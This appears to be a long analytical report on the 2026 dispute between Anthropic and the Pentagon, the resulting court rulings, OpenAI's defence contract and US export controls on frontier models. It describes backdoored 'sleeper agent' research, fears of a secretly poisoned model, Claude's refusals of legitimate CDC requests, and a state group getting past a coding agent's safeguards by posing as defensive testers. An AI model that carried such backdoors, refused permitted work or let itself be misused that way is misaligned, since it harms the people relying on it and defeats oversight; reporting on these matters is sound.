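The talks continued in private. Hegseth's formal designation was dated 3 March, and the following morning Michael sent Amodei revised contract language with the comment "I think we are very close here", but they did not reach a deal. Courts later disagreed about whether the designation was lawful.

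### What Anthropic could still control

In March the Pentagon told the California court that Anthropic might disable its technology or alter the model's behaviour during a military operation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*. The court record shows why Anthropic could not do either once the model was running.

Anthropic trains a model and gives a copy to the Pentagon or its main contractor. The Pentagon and the cloud companies then test it with prompts that resemble real work, comparing its answers with a baseline and with human responses. Anthropic replies to questions and feedback but does not run or supervise these tests. If the model passes, the copy goes into service and stays unchanged. Anthropic cannot read the prompts, change the model or switch it off. It also cannot send a small update, as a software company would, so it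 has to train a complete replacement, which the Pentagon also tests before use.

| Control | Ordinary commercial Claude | Claude Gov on military systems |
|---|---|---|
| Training, including built-in refusals | Set by Anthropic | Set by Anthropic before delivery |
| Automatic monitoring | Detects harmful use and sometimes intervenes | Records risk scores that Anthropic cannot see, and cannot intervene |
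| Usage policy | Full list of restrictions | Shorter list, enforceable only as a contract |
| Changing or stopping a model in service | Possible where Anthropic runs it | Impossible for Anthropic |

The government changed its argument as this became clear. On 17 March Michael declared it reasonably likely that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risks of future versions. By the summer the government's lawyers said that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern". They now feared that Anthropic would deliver a "poisoned" model, secretly trained to fail or disobey.

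This is technically possible, and tests might not catch it. In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained models to write secure code when a prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with hidden flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and a tester who never gave the year as 2024 would not have seen it.

But any developer could do this. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic in particular. Anthropic replied in its brief that a saboteur would have quietly accepted the Pentagon's terms instead of arguing about them in public. The company's public objections are therefore poor evidence that it planned secret sabotage, though this doesn't prove that it was trustworthy.

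### The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control

Anthropic still controlled what it trained a model to refuse. Trained refusals are part of the model's weights, so they work even on a network that the company cannot reach. They also work whatever the contract allows, so a model may still refuse a request that an "all lawful uses" clause permits soldiers to make.

In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the main American public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some prompts from the agency's staff. This was probably because developers train commercial models to withhold help with biological weapons, and legitimate questions about dangerous microbes can look like requests for such help. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work, and Amodei later told Michael that the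 problem was almost resolved.

The government's lawyers repeatedly cited these refusals against Anthropic. The district court found no sign that the CDC thought anyone had introduced them maliciously or carelessly, or that the agency was unhappy with the fix. The CDC had simply been using a version made for the general public.

The case still supports part of what Michael feared after the Caracas raid. Nobody at Anthropic decided to obstruct the CDC, but CDC staff could not get their answers until the company helped. A soldier who met a similar refusal in combat might not have time to wait. Claude Gov makes such refusals less likely, and the Pentagon can test for them and reject a version that has too many. But to repair the model, the Pentagon would need either the developer's help or both the weights and people who know how to retrain it.

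A developer would also struggle to enforce a limit precisely through training. A model asked to summarise a thousand phone records may have no way to tell whether they belong to foreign spies or to American protesters. Anthropic's two limits depended on who was using the model and for what, and limits of that kind are much easier to write into a contract than to train into a model.

Anthropic could also decline to supply the next version of its model, but that would have taken months to affect the Pentagon, which used the time to install other companies' models.

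### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached its own deal for classified work on the day of the ban. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system. The first two closely match the limits the Pentagon had just punished Anthropic for keeping.

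But the contract treats them differently. It lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes" and then describes what existing rules require. The system may not direct autonomous weapons on its own where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so the clause forbids nothing if no rule requires it. The contract also cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which requires testing and human judgement over the use of force but does not ban the weapons.

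OpenAI says later changes to laws and policies would not loosen the contract's limits, because the contract refers to them as they stand today. The wording it has published only partly supports this. It gives a date for the weapons directive but not for the phrase "law, regulation, or Department policy", which a future administration could read as referring to whatever policy is in force at the time.

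The surveillance terms became stronger on 2 March, after the backlash from staff and customers. They now bar intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data the government buys from companies. This addresses much of Anthropic's worry about legal surveillance that AI makes far more powerful. OpenAI also said that intelligence agencies within the Pentagon, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement to use its services.

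OpenAI kept more technical control than Anthropic had. It provides its models only through the cloud, and its engineers with security clearances work with the government. It also runs its own safety software, including classifiers (programs that screen for forbidden uses) that it can update. OpenAI says these measures let it verify independently that nobody crosses its red lines. Anthropic could not verify this on a classified network.

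The Pentagon cut off Anthropic partly for seeking a veto, although Anthropic could not interfere with a running model. It signed with OpenAI, which says it is better able to interfere. That claim warrants caution because OpenAI was trying to reassure its staff and customers, has published only parts of the contract, and may need the Pentagon's approval to change anything that runs on a classified system.

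OpenAI also argues that its models cannot power fully autonomous weapons because that would require installing them on the weapon. This claim is too strong, since Ukraine has flown attack drones over satellite links, and a model in a distant data centre could in principle direct such a drone for as long as the link held.

It is still unclear why the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's terms and not Anthropic's. OpenAI conceded the principle that the government may do whatever the law allows, which mattered a great deal to Michael and Hegseth. Amodei gave another explanation in an internal memo that later leaked. He called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" and wrote that the administration disliked Anthropic for not supporting Trump, favouring AI regulation and holding to its limits. OpenAI said it did not know why Anthropic had failed to get the same deal. It asked the Pentagon to offer the same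 terms to every AI company and opposed the supply chain designation.

### Removing Claude during a war

In early March the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, ordered commanders to remove Anthropic's products from all systems within 180 days. Contractors had the same deadline to stop using them for Pentagon work. The systems included those for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Davies could grant exemptions for critical work where "no viable alternative exists".

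The order gave commanders until about 1 September to remove Anthropic's products. On 5 October, about five weeks after that deadline and 220 days after Hegseth's announcement, the Pentagon told the BBC that it had stopped using them. The BBC's story, republished by MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, cited several people who said the department had still been using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran.

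Analysts used Claude to sort through large amounts of information and identify possible targets, and officials used it to prepare one-page briefs for their superiors. Much of this work went through Palantir's Maven. Lauren Kahn, the former Pentagon official, told the BBC that the delay showed such models are "not just plug and play".

For seven months, the Pentagon fought a war with the help of a company it had officially called a threat to national security. Anthropic did not use the war to bargain for better terms. It could not have shut Claude off, and it had promised an orderly handover. Refusing to help with the transition would also have risked the criminal consequences Trump had threatened.

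Most civilian agencies had no such transition. The government's personnel office blocked Claude on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury and the State Department dropped it within days. The health department, which had given Claude to all its staff in December, announced that it was disabling the service, and on 2 March told employees to work out what depended on it and look for alternatives. A careful buyer would have done that first, but the speed of these decisions suggests that the agencies could manage without Claude, at least for a while.

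### What the break cost each side

The earlier formula adds up what a government loses during the switch, the one-off cost of switching, and any lasting drop in quality. The Pentagon probably lost little during the switch, because the military kept using Claude for important work for the roughly seven months the switch took. The main exception is GenAI.mil, where the Pentagon had wanted Claude but did not get it.

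Nobody has published the one-off cost of replacing Claude, which would include engineering, security approval and retraining. Trade associations told the court that companies had lost contracts, frozen partnerships and faced re-engineering products they sold to the government. Contractors may have borne much of the cost at first, though they will try to recover it by charging more later. Any lasting difference in quality between Claude and its replacements is also unknown. No independent comparison on military work is public, and Michael, who praised the replacements, had led the effort to replace Claude.

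Anthropic's direct losses were small for a company of its size. The agreement the Pentagon cancelled was worth up to $200 million, or at most $100 million a year. All government contracts together bring in less than 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. One percent of its revenue for the first half of 2026 would be about $163 million.

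Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cost it 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers had contacted the company because they were worried about being associated with it. One partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

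Amodei gave customers a more reassuring account in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, writing on 5 March that the designation left the vast majority of them unaffected. His statement is compatible with the court filing, because he was describing the narrow formal designation and the filing also covered Hegseth's ban on all business between Anthropic and contractors. But the company had reason to reassure its customers and to emphasize the harm in court.

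The larger losses do not seem to have happened. According to WileyConnect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation*, government lawyers told the California court that military contractors could still use Claude for other work. They said the designation did not even stop contractors from using it under a general licence to write software for a national security system. The court also suspended the broader measures in late March. Anthropic's later prospectus warned that it "may experience material revenue losses" from these events, which refers to possible future losses rather than losses already suffered.

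Anthropic never gave the Pentagon permission for the two uses it opposed, and it could bear the consequences of refusing. But it did not get the Pentagon to accept that a supplier has the right to set such limits, and other companies soon signed "lawful use" terms. The dispute's clearest practical effect may be the stronger surveillance terms in OpenAI's contract, though OpenAI's own staff and customers also pushed for them. No public evidence shows that the Pentagon has used any company's model for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous killing, or that it gave up a plan to do so because Anthropic refused.

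The White House stopped being hostile to Anthropic while the Pentagon's ban was still in place. In the week before the Pentagon confirmed that it had stopped using Claude, Trump met Amodei twice at the White House and called him "great" and "fantastic".

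## Two court rulings on excluding a supplier that sets limits, 2026

On 9 March 2026 Anthropic sued the Pentagon in two courts, because the Pentagon had declared the company a supply chain risk under two laws. Anthropic won in California in August and lost in Washington in September. The laws define a supply chain risk differently, so one designation could be legal and the other not. But the judges also disagreed about why the government had acted.

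### Two laws and two courts

Congress wrote the older law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in 2010, when it worried that counterfeit parts and malicious code could reach military computers through a global supply chain. The law lets the defense secretary keep a supplier out of national security systems. The newer law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and gives a similar power to agency heads across the government.

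| | § 3252 | § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they may do to a system or product | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" it | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" it |
| Effect on how it works | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" |
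| Advance notice to the supplier | The law does not require it | The agency must give it, unless national security makes the matter urgent |
| Where the supplier can sue | A federal district court | The D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

Under both laws, the official must find in writing that excluding the supplier is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

Section 4713 cases go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, and no other court may hear them, so Anthropic could not combine its two challenges. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains that the California case also covered President Trump's order to every agency and Defense Secretary Hegseth's order to contractors.

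On 26 March Judge Rita Lin suspended all the measures before her in California. Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the § 4713 designation too, but on 8 April three judges refused. They accepted that the company would suffer some irreparable harm, because it could not later claim damages from the government. They weighed this "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They did not yet decide whether the designation was lawful.

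The refusal may have mattered more to the Pentagon than the final ruling, because it let the department keep removing Claude during the case. Most of the classified work had moved to other models before the court ruled.

### Judge Lin's ruling of 27 August

Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California decided the case without a trial because the two sides agreed on the important facts.

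Lin's first ground was free speech. Anthropic had to show that the Constitution protected what it said, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that its speech was a substantial reason for that response. Lin rejected the government's argument that a contract negotiation involves no protected speech, because Amodei had spoken publicly about the limits of government surveillance and autonomous weapons. She found evidence of the motive in the government's own statements. Hegseth had attacked the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his announcement, and the Pentagon had written in a four-page risk memo that the risk had grown partly because of Anthropic's hostility in the press.

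The government then had to prove that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused its terms quietly. Lin noted that the same limits had been in force for two years. Nobody at the Pentagon had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public.

She also relied on the government's claim that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever its contract said. She took this as a concession that Anthropic would have been designated even if it had accepted the Pentagon's terms on 27 February. That inference is less convincing, because Hegseth had threatened the designation only if Anthropic missed his deadline, which suggests that agreeing would have prevented it.

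Courts give the government more freedom to react to the speech of its employees and contractors than to the speech of the public. Lin held that the Pentagon could not rely on that freedom, because it had gone well beyond choosing its own suppliers when it told contractors to stop all business with Anthropic. She added that Anthropic would have won even under the test for employees and contractors, which is more lenient toward the government.

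Lin's second ground was due process. If the government damages a company's reputation and also removes a legal right, such as the right to compete for contracts, it normally has to give the company notice and a chance to answer first. Lin cited a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier about Hesai, a firm the Pentagon had labelled a Chinese military company. Anthropic learned the factual basis for its designation only after it sued. Earlier notice could have changed the result, because the risk memo assumed that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation, and the company could readily have explained that it could not.

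Lin also held that Anthropic did not fit the definition in § 3252. She read the law as aimed at covert acts and hacks, not at contract terms a supplier states openly. Under the Pentagon's reading, a supplier could become a potential adversary of the United States by asking probing questions or bargaining stubbornly.

The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. It told Congress that less intrusive measures were unavailable but did not discuss any. Its regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Emil Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time.

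Finally, Lin found the designation arbitrary and concluded that the stated reasons were a pretext. Michael had finished his memo one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation, and two days later he told Amodei that they were close to a deal.

In an argument that recalled the steel seizure of 1952, Anthropic said that Trump had no constitutional or statutory power to order every agency to stop using its products. Lin found that Anthropic had not shown this. She still ruled against the agencies that carried out the order, because it was retaliatory and came without due process. A president who heard the company's side first and gave the same order without attacking its views might be harder to stop.

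Lin wrote in the ruling that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI supplier and could lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic. It could have replaced Claude without any designation.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling of 25 September

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the § 4713 designation two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

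The case depended mainly on the meaning of "manipulate". The majority took it to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, which quotes from Anthropic's later petition. Anthropic openly trains Claude to decline certain tasks, so on this reading the company manipulates the model's design in a way that stops Claude from doing what a user wants. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reported that Katsas called this a "certainty" and not just a risk.

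Anthropic replied that the law is about sabotage and malice, and that it had acted in good faith. The judges accepted that it had "noble intentions" but said the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Associated Press, *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). They had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusion, because § 3252 refers to an adversary who subverts a system, which does imply a bad motive.

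The majority also thought the Pentagon had good practical reasons to worry. Claude had refused some requests from government users, and a dispute over its use in an overseas operation had left the department unsure whether it would work when needed. Lin had given much less weight to the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and to Anthropic's question about the operation.

Anthropic's two limits were only contract terms, not restrictions built into the model, but the majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" in future to block work the department considered authorised. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the court found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Lin had found no concrete reason to think Anthropic would misuse that position.

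The court let Hegseth make a "clean break" instead of taking the less intrusive step of reviewing each use of Claude separately. It doubted that the designation had hurt Anthropic more than an ordinary termination on the same grounds would have, and noted that the company's reported valuation had since passed $900 billion, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

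The due process claim failed because § 4713 lets an agency delay notice when the need is urgent. The majority accepted that the need was urgent, and found that the Pentagon had told Anthropic promptly and let it contest the decision afterwards. It treated the Pentagon's procedural failings as harmless because it thought earlier notice would not have changed Hegseth's mind. Lin had rejected a similar argument, reasoning that Hegseth's commitment to his decision did not show that better information could never have changed it.

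On the free speech claim, the majority concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term it thought essential, not for the company's opinions. The Pentagon had worked with Anthropic through years of public advocacy on AI safety, and kept negotiating after Amodei published articles calling for limits. This history is good evidence that the Pentagon did not punish Anthropic for its general views on AI. It is a weaker response to Lin's finding that officials were angry that the company had taken this particular dispute to the public.

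The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented. At the hearing in May, she had said she saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Law & Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*. The National Law Review reports that she would read "otherwise manipulate" in light of the verbs before it, limiting it to subversive or deceptive acts. A broader reading, she warned, would let the government designate any contractor that enforces a lawful restriction the government dislikes.

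Each reading has some support in the text. Congress wrote "any person" in § 4713 after using "an adversary" in the older law, and it attached "maliciously" to only one of the verbs. But if "manipulate" covers any control over how a product works, Congress hardly needed to mention sabotage. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) faults the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own statements describe a different kind of threat.

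### One supplier under both definitions

Suppose a company trains its model never to select a human target without an officer's approval. The company tells the Pentagon about this refusal before the sale and describes it in the manual.

This company is not a supply chain risk under Lin's reading of § 3252. It is not an adversary, and it has not subverted anything, because the buyer knows exactly what it is getting. The company does meet the definition in § 4713 as the majority reads it, because it is a "person" and, by training the model, has controlled the design so as to deny the user a function. Henderson would find that the company does not meet that definition, because it deceived nobody.

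If the company had promised to remove the refusal and then secretly left it in, it would probably be a risk on all three readings. If it had put the limit only in its contract, it would not have altered the model, but the majority's reasoning suggests the Pentagon could still cite the contract as a sign of what the company might train into the next version.

The majority's definition is wide enough to cover most of the software industry. The National Law Review points out that a company that can suspend a customer for not paying could "deny" access to its product, and that one that can send updates could "manipulate" it. OpenAI describes safety filters that it can update, so it would seem to fit the definition at least as well as Anthropic did. All the leading developers train their models to refuse some requests.

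A definition this broad does little to distinguish dangerous suppliers from safe ones, so that distinction depends on the findings that exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure would be enough. The court deferred to Hegseth on both findings.

### What the government can still do to a supplier

| Measure against Anthropic | Result |
|---|---|
| Trump's order that every agency stop using its products | Lin ruled it unlawful retaliation and barred agencies from carrying it out |
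| Hegseth's order that military contractors end all business with it | Lin ruled it unlawful, and the government conceded that no law authorised it |
| Designation under § 3252 | Lin set it aside |
| Designation under § 4713 | The D.C. Circuit upheld it |
| Ending contracts or choosing another supplier | Lin left the Pentagon free to do this lawfully |

Contractors may not use Claude in their Pentagon work but may use it for commercial customers. The D.C. Circuit's ruling does not bar Claude from the rest of the federal government.

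The boundary of Pentagon work is harder to define. The standard contract clause forbids contractors from supplying or using a banned product "as part of the performance of the contract". The National Law Review asks whether this covers an accounting tool that runs on Claude, or another company's program that includes Claude. It expects some contractors to avoid the uncertainty by dropping Anthropic altogether, which would give the government part of what Hegseth's unlawful order had demanded.

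In California, the government said contractors could still use Claude to write software for the Pentagon. WileyConnect shows that this assurance concerned only the § 3252 designation, and the government added that the Pentagon could forbid such use by other means. Because the standard clause covers use as well as supply, a contractor would be unwise to rely on the assurance now.

Lin's ruling sets a legal limit on P, the retaliation a company expects for refusing. The D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the government impose a smaller penalty without proving bad intent. Anthropic can bear that smaller penalty because it earns very little from government contracts. But a start-up that sells mainly to military contractors could lose most of its customers, so the threat of exclusion may be enough to make it comply.

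The rulings also give companies a reason to keep quiet about training their models to refuse some requests. The D.C. Circuit counted Anthropic's openness about such training against the company, although Lin's ruling protected its public criticism. A developer might respond by putting fewer limits into its models and more into its contracts, where they are harder to enforce.

### Rehearing and appeals

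On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, either before the same three judges or before the full court ("en banc"). In its petition, the company argues that the majority turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor. It also argues that the Pentagon bypassed the law's protections for suppliers, that the ruling conflicts with the court's own due process decisions, and that the majority ignored plain evidence of retaliation.

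Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former national security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request for a rehearing (Foretek (2026), in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government opposed it on 18 November, saying the case raises no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That claim is hard to reconcile with a definition that could cover most software suppliers.

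Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The full court had apparently not decided by early December.

In California, the government appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states. Both sides asked that court to wait for the D.C. Circuit's ruling. It is unclear whether the government has also appealed the August judgment. If the Ninth Circuit upheld Lin's free speech ruling and the D.C. Circuit's ruling stood, the two appeals courts would have given different accounts of why the Pentagon punished the company, and the Supreme Court might have to choose between them.

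## Governments outside the United States and access to American models

A foreign government that wants to use an American model needs the consent of both the developer and the US government. European governments met refusals from both in 2026, when Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April and the US government restricted its successor in June. Before then, the International Criminal Court's prosecutor had lost a Microsoft email account after American sanctions.

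Using more than one American developer protects a country's access to models if one company cuts it off, but not if Washington orders all of them to do so. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each developer has a 10 percent chance of cutting the country off in a given year, and that Washington has a 5 percent chance of ordering all of them to. With one supplier, the country has about an 86 percent chance of keeping its access (0.90 × 0.95). With two that decide independently, the chance rises to about 94 percent (0.99 × 0.95), and adding more American suppliers cannot raise it above 95 percent.

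### Where the computing power and the models are

The most quoted figure is that the United States and China have 90 percent of the computing power for frontier AI. Woodward and Rogoyski repeat it from *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of national AI projects by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS took it from an Epoch AI estimate for May 2025, which is now more than 18 months old. That estimate gives the United States about 75 percent and China about 15 percent. Froman gives the same shares, probably from the same source.

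It also counts chips by location, but ownership matters more to a government worried about being cut off, because an American company has to obey American orders in its European data centres too. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses Epoch AI's ownership data to put China's share at about 11 percent, measured by electrical power.

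CNAS says that American and Chinese companies developed virtually all of the top models on the July 2026 LMArena leaderboard, which ranks models by users' votes. Votes are a poor measure of how well a model finds software flaws, but the result is so lopsided that a better measure would probably not change it much.

### Waiting for Mythos

Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. About 50 organisations, mostly American companies, could use it to repair their own software under a programme called Project Glasswing.

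Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, got early access to Anthropic's Mythos and examined it in April. The Decoder reported that Germany's cybersecurity agency, which was talking to Anthropic at the time, learned something about how the model worked but could not test it. AISI may have got more access because it could tell Anthropic useful things about the model.

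Anthropic soon wanted to extend Mythos access to about 120 companies, but the White House objected, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). Japanese organisations were among those waiting for access. Officials were reportedly worried about security, and also that more users would leave too little computing power for the US government's own use of Mythos, according to Newsquawk's *Anthropic looks to give more companies and organizations access*, citing the Japanese newspaper Nikkei. An ally can therefore miss out on a model just because the supplier's home government has priority.

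The European Commission asked Anthropic for weeks for access to its most advanced cybersecurity model, without success. Meanwhile, OpenAI offered its own cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to the Commission and to European governments and businesses, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. In late May, senior Commission officials went to San Francisco to press Anthropic in person. Anthropic said it needed Washington's clearance before giving any foreign government access, according to Quartz (2026).

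Over the following weekend Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, could join Glasswing (Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026)). On 2 June the company announced about 150 new members in more than 15 countries but did not name them (Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026)). Capital Brief, citing the Financial Times, reported that they included NATO, ENISA and the South Korean companies Samsung, SK Hynix and SK Telecom.

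### The export controls of June 2026

A week later Anthropic released two new versions built on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only vetted Glasswing partners could use it.

On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a copy of the letter described by News Times (2026). The order even covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

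| Date in 2026 | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Released to vetted partners | Released to the public |
| 12 June | Controls imposed; Anthropic withdraws it from everyone | Controls imposed; Anthropic withdraws it from everyone |
| 26 June | Washington exempts a list of American organisations | Still withdrawn |
| 30 June | Controls lifted | Controls lifted |
| 1 July | Available to some American organisations; talks on foreign partners continue | Available worldwide |

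The controls lasted 18 days. Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The letter was prompted by a report from Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards.

The two sides disagree about how serious the problem was. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the method could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Its claim rests on its own tests, and Anthropic had every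 reason to play the problem down. If the results are right, the order kept very little from attackers.

Lawyers found the order's legal reasoning new. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to classify some remote use as one. Lutnick's letter treated such use as an export already. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) also found no precedent for a licence requirement that applied to every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

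Woodward and Rogoyski expect the precedent to spread beyond one company, and in practice it already has. In late June, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, without any published order. The precedent is weaker as law, because the department withdrew the controls before a court had much chance to test them. But the department did not give up the power it had claimed, and can restrict access again.

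The order also hurt American customers, which must have added to the pressure to lift it. A developer that could verify nationality would have cut off only foreign customers, and the US government could have kept such a ban longer with less harm to itself. The partial release of 26 June worked that way.

### Effects abroad

Businesses that had built Fable 5 into their work had to stop partway through tasks. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, blamed overreliance on certain models and said it is "never a good idea to have one option", according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

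It is unclear whether ENISA ever used Mythos. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says the EU lost its access within days of the offer, but Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that a Commission spokesperson still spoke of hoping to gain access on 1 July.

Competitors took advantage of the order. The day after it, the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released an open-weight model with a promise of borderless access, and Japan's Sakana advertised frontier capability "without the risk of export controls", Lawfare reported. Such a model takes longer than a day to build, so the order can have influenced only the timing and the advertising. CEPA, a think tank that works on transatlantic relations, argues that European and Asian customers are now looking for less erratic suppliers. This is plausible, but 18 days is a short time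 to change suppliers.

### Defenders without the best models

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that a ban like this can deprive a country's defenders of the best models while its attackers keep models that are nearly as good. Attackers can train the safeguards out of an open-weight model, or use a closed one through an ordinary account. In 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group took the second route with Anthropic's coding agent. The group passed its attacks off as defensive testing, and the agent did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work against about 30 organisations. A few of the attacks succeeded.

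The argument depends on how close attackers can get to the frontier. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, then the most capable open-weight model.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in a web browser's engine that it could exploit to run any code, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network | 17 | 28.5 |
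| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would have got less help from them than the table suggests. On these results, "near-frontier" fairly described what attackers could do to a weakly defended network, but not the hardest kind of exploit. Open-weight models have improved considerably since then.

Anthropic predicted on 2 June that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and might release them without safeguards. The advantage of early access is therefore temporary. If attackers obtained such a model in December 2026, an American company that joined Glasswing in April would have had eight months to find and repair flaws in its software, while a European agency that started in July would have had five.

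Countries without access to American models still get some benefit from others' access. Glasswing's first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and many of the newer members maintain software that governments around the world use. A ministry in Berlin gets a repaired web browser as soon as it updates, but it gets no such help with an old benefits system that only it uses.

The June order also tested the argument only mildly, because defenders abroad still had Anthropic's older models and the EU had GPT-5.5-Cyber. Woodward and Rogoyski concede that most successful intrusions exploit basic failings such as unpatched systems, and that much defensive work doesn't need a frontier model. They cite no attack that succeeded because a defender had lost access. But the order fits their argument in one respect, because it took Mythos 5 away from vetted defenders over a weakness in the safeguards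 of Fable 5, a different product.

### Responses in Brussels, London and Abu Dhabi

Governments were already looking for alternatives before June. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts 184 government-backed projects in 67 countries, up from one in January 2023. About half of the national infrastructure and model projects have an American partner. CNAS points out that a national data centre full of American chips only moves the dependence to another layer.

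| | European Union | United Kingdom | United Arab Emirates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Aims to raise €200 billion | £2 billion for public computing, £500 million to back domestic firms | About $148 billion at home and abroad since early 2024 |
| Computing power | Four or five planned sites with about 100,000 chips each | 21 exaFLOPS in early 2026, up from about 2 a year earlier | Framework with Washington for a 5-gigawatt campus |
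| Models | Mistral's, some of them open-weight | Open-weight national model due in late 2026 | Falcon, an open-weight family |
| Treatment in June 2026 | No exemption | No exemption | No exemption |

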